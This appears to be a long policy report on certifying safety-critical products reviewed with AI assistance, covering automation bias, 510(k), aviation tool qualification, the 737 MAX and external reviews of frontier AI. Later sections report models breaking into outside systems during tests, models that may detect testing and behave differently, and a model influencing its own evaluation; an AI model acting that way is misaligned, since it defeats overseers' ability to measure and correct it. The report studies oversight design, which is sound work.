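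Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983. The more reliable the automation, the less often its operator has to step in, so the operator is out of practice when a difficult case comes. An engineer who has spent three years confirming A1's reports would be badly prepared to review a module in which A1 had missed a fatal fault.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an eye-tracking study that shows how breast-screening readers can come to miss the same cancers as an AI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

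Suppose the same happened with pump software, and A1 missed 20% of faults. An engineer who had not seen A1's report would miss 29% of those, so 5.8% of all faults would escape both. An engineer who had read the report would miss 61% of them, so 12.2% of all faults would escape. The second engineer would catch only about half as many of the faults A1 missed as the first. The study was small and contained far more AI errors than normal screening would, so these figures are only a rough guide.

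### Experts who receive wrong advice

The most dramatic results come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. The drop in real work is probably smaller, because few certifiers would buy an AI that was wrong so often, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

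AI advice can still help overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, looked at an AI's answer and its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did. The sources were not assigned at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. Still, a certifier should expect a wrong verdict from A1 to be more persuasive when it cites a clause of a standard.

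In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice made medical experts' judgments less accurate overall. The experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. Across 560 assessments with AI support, they abandoned 38 correct judgments after wrong advice and corrected 29 wrong ones after good advice.

The total harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In a trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists became less accurate by adopting its error in 12 (0.2% of all observations). When the AI is this accurate, a reviewer's tendency to adopt its errors does less harm, but the reviewer also has fewer errors to catch.

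The best evidence in favour of AI-assisted reviewers is a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. But in a smaller trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the results differ because a radiologist can check a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. This hypothesis has not been tested. If it is right, engineers will make good use of A1 when it supplies an input that triggers a fault, but less when it passes a module, because a pass gives them nothing specific to check.

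### Programmers who review AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested the task closest to a software certifier's. They asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

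Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks and missed it in the other 61%. In 79% of the failures with a usable rating, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

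Nobody in this study reviewed code without an AI, so the 61% can't be attributed to automation bias alone. Most participants were intermediate programmers, and a notified body's specialists should do better. The finding about confidence may matter more to a certifier, because it means that reviewers' stated confidence is a poor guide to which approvals to recheck.

An earlier experiment, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), had 29 professional developers review code either manually from scratch or starting from an automated review. Those given an automated review concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems, but they found no more of the serious ones and saved no time, according to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026).

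### Whether skills decline

The evidence on lost skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible polyps on a screen. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before their centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

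Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The confidence interval includes a modest decline but excludes one as large as the Polish study's adjusted estimate. However, the AI hadn't raised these doctors' detection rate while they were using it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

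Colonoscopists who use AI still examine every patient themselves, but an engineer who reads only the modules that A1 flags stops doing part of the job. Neither study therefore rules out a larger loss of skill in certification. Regular unaided practice is the obvious precaution, though nobody seems to have run a trial of how much is enough.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

A reviewer who writes down a verdict before opening A1's report can't have copied it. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of procedure reduced over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate over-reliance if reviewers can change their verdicts afterwards. The physicians in Chanda's study, the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*, and the participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, had all recorded their own judgments first.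 In the X-ray study, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students.

An engineer's first verdict, reached before reading A1's report, is most useful if the certifier keeps it. After reading the report, the engineer could be allowed to add faults to the verdict freely but to withdraw one only after a bench test. The engineer would have to read everything before the AI saved any time. Reading the pump's 200,000 lines of code would take 1,000 hours, so a notified body could do this for the hazard analysis and a few critical modules, but not for the whole program.

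Simpler prompts have had some success. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists the marks of a first reader, sometimes an AI and sometimes a person. Telling the radiologists which it was raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. They corrected the AI's errors about twice as readily as a colleague's, but mostly by rejecting its false alarms. Whether the first reader was an AI or a person, they found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed.

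*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians, some of whom saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating averaged assessments from three other language models, so an error that all three shared with ChatGPT would get a green rating.

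### Planted faults in the reviewer's queue

Airports have long tested their security screeners during normal work. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns at once whether they caught it. This gives a miss rate for each screener. It also makes weapons appear on screen more often, which helps because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

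Reviewers also raise more false alarms when faults are more frequent. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' verdicts on 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with the verdicts from the original screening, where cancer was rare. Sensitivity rose from 61% to 81%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 33%. Part of the change may have come from reading for a study instead of a clinic, and no certifier would plant faults in half of its files.

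The alertness that follows a visible failure may not last. In Dissanayake's study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it favours planting faults frequently rather than in a single annual exercise.

A certifier would have to plant faults that A1 passes, since otherwise the reviewer could just confirm what A1 flagged. It would also need to record every planted fault so that it doesn't question a manufacturer about one it planted. Even then, it would learn little about any one reviewer. Showing that a reviewer's miss rate is below 10% takes 29 planted faults, even if the reviewer catches them all. A reviewer who handles 100 files a year, five of them with a planted fault, would need about six years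 to see that many.

### Full manual review of a random sample

Reviewers who see one case at a time may never notice that an AI is performing badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before independent researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. To detect this kind of failure, a certifier has to examine a random sample of what its AI passed, without looking at the AI's findings.

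Suppose a certifier receives 10,000 submissions a year, approves them all with A1's help, and has enough staff to fully review a sample of 200, or 2% of approvals.

| | Fault in 1% of approvals | Fault in 0.01% of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty approvals a year | 100 | 1 |
| Expected number in the sample | 2 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the sample contains at least one | 87% | 2% |
| Chance that reviewers find at least one, if they miss 61% of faults | 55% | 0.8% |

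The sample is fairly good at revealing the common fault. If an AI designer keeps making a mistake that A1 keeps missing, one discovery is enough for engineers to write a specific test and run it on the other 9,800 approvals. But the sample gives only a rough estimate of how often the fault occurs. If reviewers find two faulty approvals in 200, the 95% confidence interval for the whole year runs from about 12 to 360 faulty approvals.

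If the reviewers find no faulty approvals, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5%, or 150 faulty approvals, assuming the reviewers miss none. With a miss rate of 61%, as in Dissanayake's study, the bound rises to 3.8%.

The sample is very unlikely to include a rare fault. If one approval a year is faulty, the certifier would have to sample every year for about 34 years to have an even chance of drawing a faulty one. A faulty approval could be for an insulin pump worn by 50,000 people. Sampling the most dangerous products more heavily would help, as long as the certifier still draws some of the others at random.

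Full reviews also take a lot of engineers' time. If every submission were as long as the pump's software, about 125 engineers would need a year to read 200 of them. But those engineers would get the unaided practice that their ordinary work no longer provides.

### What a signature adds

The argument for requiring a signature on a certificate is about responsibility, since signing doesn't reveal any fault that A1 missed. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) describes the first FDA warning letter about a company's use of AI for compliance. The company's representatives allegedly said they didn't know about certain requirements because their AI had not flagged them. The law firm interprets the letter to mean that "Reliance on AI is not a defense against regulatory violations."

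A signer who can't blame the AI has a reason to demand A1's test results, insist on random reviews and refuse approval when the evidence is weak. Similarly, chief executives who sign company accounts are responsible for the system used to check the invoices, even though they don't check them personally.

Critics can reply that investors know this about chief executives, whereas a patient who sees that a qualified engineer approved a pump will assume that the engineer examined it. If the engineer did not, the signature gives false reassurance, and the patient may be worse off than with a certificate stating that the software had been through A1 alone. The signer may also become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. Liability does not always encourage independence either.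 Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one, and a signer in that position may find it safer to agree with the AI.

The reply is right about what most people take a signature to mean, but a certifier could keep signatures and state what each one covers. The certificate could say that an engineer read the specification, the hazard analysis and the 27 modules that A1 flagged, and that A1 alone examined the other 173. It could also give the rates at which A1 and the certifier's own reviewers miss planted faults. Few patients would read this, but insurers, hospitals and regulators could, and a signer who had to publish those rates would have a strong reason to improve them.

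## How existing approval regimes would break

Few regulators ask what share of faults an assessor misses. Instead, regulators trust a product because it resembles an earlier one, because a predictable software tool checked it, or because the manufacturer's engineers vouch for it. Some of these reasons have already failed for products that people designed, so fixing the rules only for AI would leave those weaknesses in place.

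### Approval by similarity to an earlier device

Most moderate-risk medical devices that need FDA review reach the US market under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer names a predicate, which is a device already legally on sale, and argues that its own device is substantially equivalent. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The imaginary insulin pump could well take this route, since the FDA cleared the Omnipod 5, a real pump that adjusts its own doses, under 510(k) in 2022.

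The reasoning works only if the predicate was safe and the new device adds no new ways to fail. The ASR hip implant, made by the Johnson & Johnson company DePuy, shows what can happen when nobody establishes either point. Its metal ball turns inside a metal cup. According to Innolitics' *K040627* (2005), a copy of the FDA file, DePuy named three predicates for the cup that the FDA cleared in August 2005: its own Pinnacle metal-on-metal cups, Wright Medical's Transcend system, and the Ultima line of heads and adapter sleeves.

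The ASR then became a predicate for a later cup. Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* lists it alongside other predicates, including a Lunceford cup whose file number dates from 1982. Innolitics' *K080991* (2008) records that the FDA cleared a further extension of the range in July 2008, for which DePuy supplied no clinical data, only a comparison of design and materials with earlier devices.

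In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced such links back through the files and counted 95 different devices among the implant's ancestors. They warned that many predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some had gone out of use because of poor clinical results.

The ASR's cup was also shallower than most, so the ball could wear against its edge and shed metal into the surrounding tissue. In August 2010 DePuy recalled the implant worldwide, after the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. About 93,000 people had received one. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Implant, 58 mm* (2010), a separate recall record for one size of the ASR 300 cup, lists all three ASR clearances.

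Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that about 44% of 510(k) devices with a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices with such a predicate were about six times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices without one. Device type may explain part of that association, because infusion pumps have many recalls and their predicates are usually other infusion pumps. Even so, a recalled predicate should count as a warning, and the 510(k) route let manufacturers use it as support for a new device.

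None of this involved AI. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine had already recommended replacing the 510(k) process in 2011, because comparing a new device with one that was never assessed does not assess the new device, but Congress kept the process. In 2016, though, the FDA began requiring full premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips, with clinical evidence for the device itself.

### Similarity without a human lineage

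A new product's similarity to a safe older one is evidence of safety when both would fail from the same causes. A company's second pump usually reuses code from its first, and some of the engineers who work on it have spent years answering complaints about the first. If the old dosing code has run in 50,000 pumps without a serious fault, that record is some evidence that the same code will be safe in a new pump.

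An AI designer can break this connection by writing all 200 modules from scratch while keeping the same intended use, hourly limit and results in every documented test. The two pumps would look equivalent to a reviewer, but the years of safe use come from code that the new pump doesn't contain.

The AI designer can also make the new pump look equivalent to an older device on paper. If it has access to decades of public 510(k) summaries, it can search for the predicate that makes the differences look smallest and describe the pump in that predicate's vocabulary. An AI assessor that compares blocks of text would then find a close match. This problem is older than the loss of shared code and shared experience, since human consultants have always chosen predicates strategically, but AI makes the practice easier.

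Chains of small changes are also an old problem. Suppose the first pump refuses to dose on a glucose reading more than 10 minutes old, and each new generation accepts readings 10% older than its predicate did. No single step looks alarming, but after ten generations the pump accepts readings up to 26 minutes old. The FDA's review time limits how fast such a chain can grow. However, manufacturers decide which changes are big enough to need a new submission, and an AI designer can produce many changes that each seem too small to need one.

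A better comparison would test how the pumps behave rather than compare their descriptions. Engineers could run the new pump and its predicate on the same bench with the same simulated patients, including days when the sensor fails or the clock changes, and explain every difference in dose. They should also compare the new pump with a fixed standard, so that drift accumulated over successive pumps is visible. Since 2019, the FDA has done something similar for certain well-understood device types by letting a manufacturer show that its device meets set performance criteria instead of testing it directly against a predicate. The FDA also sets requirements that every automated insulin dosing device must meet. These repairs would have helped before AI, and they are the only ones discussed here that are still meaningful when the new code is not derived from earlier code.

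### Tool qualification in aviation

Aircraft makers must show regulators that their software is fit to fly. Most use DO-178C, a standard that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. It assigns software a level according to the worst effect a failure could have, from destroying the aircraft (level A) to no effect on safety (level E).

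Engineers use software tools for much of this work. If they rely on a tool's output without checking it in the usual way, they must qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330. The required rigour depends on the software level and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

- **Criterion 1** covers tools that could put an error into the aircraft. An example is a program that turns a diagram of the flight controls into code.
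- **Criterion 2** covers tools that could miss an error and whose results also justify skipping some other step. An example is an analyser that proves a program never divides by zero, if the engineers then leave out the tests that would have looked for this.
- **Criterion 3** covers other tools that could miss an error. An example is a program that reports which lines of code the tests have run.

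There are five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Software level | Effect of a failure | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

So the developers of the code generator for flight controls must work almost as carefully as people who write flight-control software by hand. The program that reports which lines have run needs only TQL-5, which mainly means showing that it does what the engineers need in the setting where they use it.

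That program suits the procedure well. It has a simple requirement, which is to report every line that no test has run. Engineers can write small programs in which they know which lines those are, and compare them with the tool's report. A given version, say 4.2, will give the same report next year as it does today. When version 4.3 comes out, engineers can read what changed and repeat the tests.

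A language model that reviews code has no comparable requirement. The instruction "find the dangerous faults" doesn't define the correct output for a given program. The model's developer may also replace it several times a year, and nobody can list what changed inside it. Freezing the model prevents updates, and fixing its random choices as well can make its answers repeatable. But a repeatable tool can still be unpredictable. If renaming a variable turns a correct warning into a pass, the model will make the same mistake every time, and the engineers won't know which other names would have the same effect.

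DO-178C also has a gap that AI would widen. An AI designer that writes flight-control code falls under criterion 1, and nobody knows how to qualify a language model to TQL-1. But the designer needs no qualification if something else fully verifies its code. An AI assessor that does this falls under criterion 2 or 3 and needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5, so the argument for the whole program would rest on a tool that received less scrutiny than the designer would have needed.

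This was a reasonable rule when a verification tool was one check among several. If a human review, a set of tests and an analyser each miss 20% of faults independently, only 0.8% get past all three. If the same AI does the review, writes the tests and interprets the analysis, with the same blind spot each time, up to 20% get past. Regulators could respond by setting the level according to how much of the verification depends on one model, and by asking for its coincident-failure ratio with the designer. Or the manufacturer could rely on a proof checker for the properties it can state formally. A proof checker fits the existing procedure because it is a small fixed program with a clear requirement. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets formal proofs replace some tests.

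### Aviation guidance on machine learning

Aviation authorities have so far concentrated on AI on board aircraft. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them, but not systems that keep learning in service. EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and test the finished network separately. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn this approach into formal guidance.

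In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes during use. It favours starting with learned AI in less critical roles to gain experience. It also tells engineers not to personify AI, so that responsibility stays with people.

A frozen network that recognises runways could satisfy this guidance, because engineers can describe the cameras, weather and range of distances involved. An AI assessor that reads any program and any specification has no comparable limits on its inputs. Neither the 2024 concept paper nor the roadmap explains how an applicant could qualify a general language model to review aircraft software.

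### Delegation to the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of an aircraft. Its Organization Designation Authorization programme lets a manufacturer's employees decide on its behalf whether many parts of a design comply with the rules. Boeing, for example, pays the employees who do this work, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they make these decisions. The arrangement assumes that they know the aircraft better than outsiders could, and that they will tell the FAA about problems even when doing so hurts the company.

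Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, until the pilots lost control. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tailplane per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

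In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing's certification documents described it in fragments, and nobody had evaluated it as a complete system. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its own employees who acted for the FAA.

In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, and that it had found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of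 the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each representative, bans managers from interfering with them, and restricts delegation for new safety-critical features until the FAA has checked the assumptions behind them. The FAA also took back final approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and waited until September 2025 to let Boeing resume part of that work. But in February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law reported that some Boeing employees still doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation.

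AI designers weaken the first assumption, that the manufacturer's staff know the product best. In the MAX case, somebody at Boeing knew about the ten seconds, but that knowledge didn't reach the FAA. With an AI-designed pump or aircraft, there may be no employee who knows of a dangerous feature. This would be a new kind of failure, and protecting people who speak up wouldn't reveal the feature.

AI assessors strengthen the second assumption in one way and weaken it in another. They have no careers to protect, but the manufacturer writes their instructions, picks their version and decides which of their reports to send. Suppose an assessor misses a certain fault in 20% of runs, independently each time, and the manufacturer runs it until it passes the module. The chance of at least one pass within five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. No manager has to threaten anybody, and each engineer involved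 may think the earlier warnings were false alarms. Congress learned about the pressure at Boeing from emails, surveys and employees who were willing to testify, but a manufacturer can alter an AI's instructions without pressuring an employee who could later testify.

The regulator could fix this by controlling the assessor. It could run its own frozen copy of the assessor on the submitted version of the software, log every run, and allow a second run only under rules it set beforehand. If the manufacturer wants to use an assessor during development, the regulator should keep a different one for the final check.

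### Outside reviews of frontier AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly assess their own risks and invite outsiders to look at the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in February and raised it to "low" after its models broke into outside systems during tests.

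METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did.

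METR's review was light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could judge the reasoning but not examine the systems the report described. TÜV Rheinland was in a similar position with PIP's file. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

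A judgment that rests on limited capability goes out of date as capability grows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grew by about 85% between mid-July, the date METR's review covered, and the day the review was published. Longer software tasks don't translate directly into an ability to cause a catastrophe. Still, an aircraft certificate can stand for decades because the aircraft stays much the same, while an AI developer may already be using a stronger model by the time the review of the last one appears. Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which weakens the one ground that METR found convincing.

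Access has improved. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and that it would give up any veto over their risk analysis. In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information in the review, but METR could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research, while Anthropic believed they had not.

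More access gives METR better evidence but no standard to judge it against, whereas a notified body can at least compare the insulin pump with an hourly limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because AI companies don't yet make structured claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape control.

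Much of this weakness would exist in any voluntary scheme, because the company under review writes the case for approval, chooses what evidence to show and can withdraw its cooperation. AI adds a new problem, because the product may detect when it is being tested and behave differently, which an insulin pump does only if someone programs it to.

### Models that help with their own evaluation

In two documents from February 2026, developers report using a model to help evaluate itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, says that staff used the model to debug its own evaluation software and analyse results under time pressure. It acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex says that early versions helped debug the model's own training and diagnose its test results.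 Neither document reports how often the model missed problems in this work. Anthropic's August report also includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

Using Claude to debug test software is riskier than using it to review a risk report. People can read Claude's objections to a report and decide whether they are right, so the review can only add to what they know, provided nobody counts a lack of objections as approval. But an unnoticed error in debugging the test software can change every score that follows. A developer could reduce this danger by having a different model or a person rerun a sample of the tests from the original files.

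Anthropic's search for its own security incidents shows how such an error can come to light. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search in which AI agents looked for test sessions where Claude might have reached the internet. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's staff noticed the missed transcripts only in August, while collecting material for METR.

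Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. By the formula for planted faults, finding all four puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 53%, assuming the four are typical. All of them came from one partner's misconfigured tests, so they provide little evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of incident. Having to prepare evidence for an outsider, METR, was enough to expose the gap before METR had examined anything.

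### Connecticut's independent verifiers

Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five "independent verification organizations" to check AI models, in a pilot running from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Fathom, which supports the scheme, says developers can choose whether to take part.

Under the Act, each prospective verifier names the harms it wants to cover and proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets that would show whether a model meets it. The department then approves or rejects the application. Two verifiers could therefore certify similar models against different limits, and a developer would have a reason to choose the verifier with the looser limits. Fathom's statement instead describes the verifiers as checking AI products against safety standards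 that the state sets.

Verifiers must reassess a model after a material change to its training data, setting or intended use. The commissioner can remove a verifier if a verified model causes the kind of harm that verification was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. A developer can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but not when the state brings the case. It also can't use the verification if it misled the verifier or ignored a required correction.

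This design deals fairly well with dishonest developers, but less well with verifiers that make honest mistakes. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, and a rare harm will probably not have occurred by then. The Act also has no rule on whether verifiers may use AI in their work. But it lets the commissioner demand any additional information from applicants, so the state could, without passing another law, require them to disclose their AI assessors and how often those assessors miss planted faults.

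### Authorisation in stages

Regulators could also stop treating approval as a single event. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before release capture a model at one moment, while many harms appear only in use. The paper favours independent certification, which its publisher, the Digital Trust Council, promotes, but the point doesn't depend on that proposal. In Britain, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) recommended authorising products in stages, with monitoring after release.

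For the insulin pump, a regulator might first allow 1,000 wearers for six months, which gives 500 patient-years of use. If no wearer suffers a serious dosing error, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.6% a year on the error rate. At that rate, 50,000 wearers would suffer 300 serious errors a year, so the next stage should have far fewer than 50,000 wearers. If the true rate is one error in 10,000 patient-years, the first stage has only about a 5% chance of revealing even one error, although 50,000 wearers would suffer about five a year.

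Monitoring can find violations that harm nobody, as well as injuries. The same 1,000 pumps would calculate about 53 million doses in six months, and a short fixed program could check every one against the hourly limit and the age of the glucose reading, without an AI assessor. But the program can find only violations of rules that somebody has written down. To find other faults, the regulator depends on unusual glucose levels and on reports from patients and doctors.

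Frequent updates would undo much of this. If the AI designer rewrites the dosing software every month, each version gets only 83 patient-years of use in the first stage. If no serious errors occur in that time, the regulator can conclude only that their rate is below 3.6% a year, instead of 0.6%. Manufacturers already release updates, but a human team seldom replaces all of the code at once, so most of the old record still applies. With an AI designer, the regulator would have to count only the experience gathered since the dosing code last changed, and require the manufacturer to keep that code unchanged until the stage ends.
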